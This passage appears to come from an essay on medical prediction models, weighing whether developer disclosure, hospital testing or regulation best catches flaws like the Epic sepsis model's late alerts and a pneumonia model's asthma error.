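Disclosure would have helped more in the sepsis case than in the pneumonia case. If Epic had published its definition of sepsis onset, along with the model's results using only predictions made before treatment began, a hospital could have seen that the alerts often came after the doctor had already acted. Michigan had the expertise to test this itself and eventually did, but many hospitals, especially independent ones, do not test most of their models.

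Disclosing a model's unsolved problems does not protect patients much if hospitals are less able than the developers to solve them. The team behind the pneumonia network could have disclosed the asthma problem and the lack of patients treated at home, and hospitals could then have avoided using the model for anyone with asthma. But hospitals would have had no better way than the team did of finding the next such error, and with only inpatient records they would have had no data to correct it.

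A regulator, unlike a hospital, can demand unpublished results and set the same standard for every company, so that a cautious developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. But Epic's first sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals by 2021, and the FDA did not clear TREWS until 2026. A developer who waited for a regulator to object could have sold a poor model for years. A regulator might also have missed the asthma error, because the usual test on past inpatients could not reveal it.

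All three views therefore depend on somebody checking whether the evidence fits the use, and the developer can do this first. If the developer's data include no patients who went without a treatment, it should not offer the model for deciding who can go without that treatment, even if hospitals would accept the risk. If the model suits its purpose but may perform differently elsewhere, as Epic's second version does, the developer should disclose its results in full, including those for patients whose treatment had not begun, and help each hospital run a silent trial. Regulators would do most good by requiring every company to disclose those results, because hospitals that cannot test a model themselves have no other way to get them.
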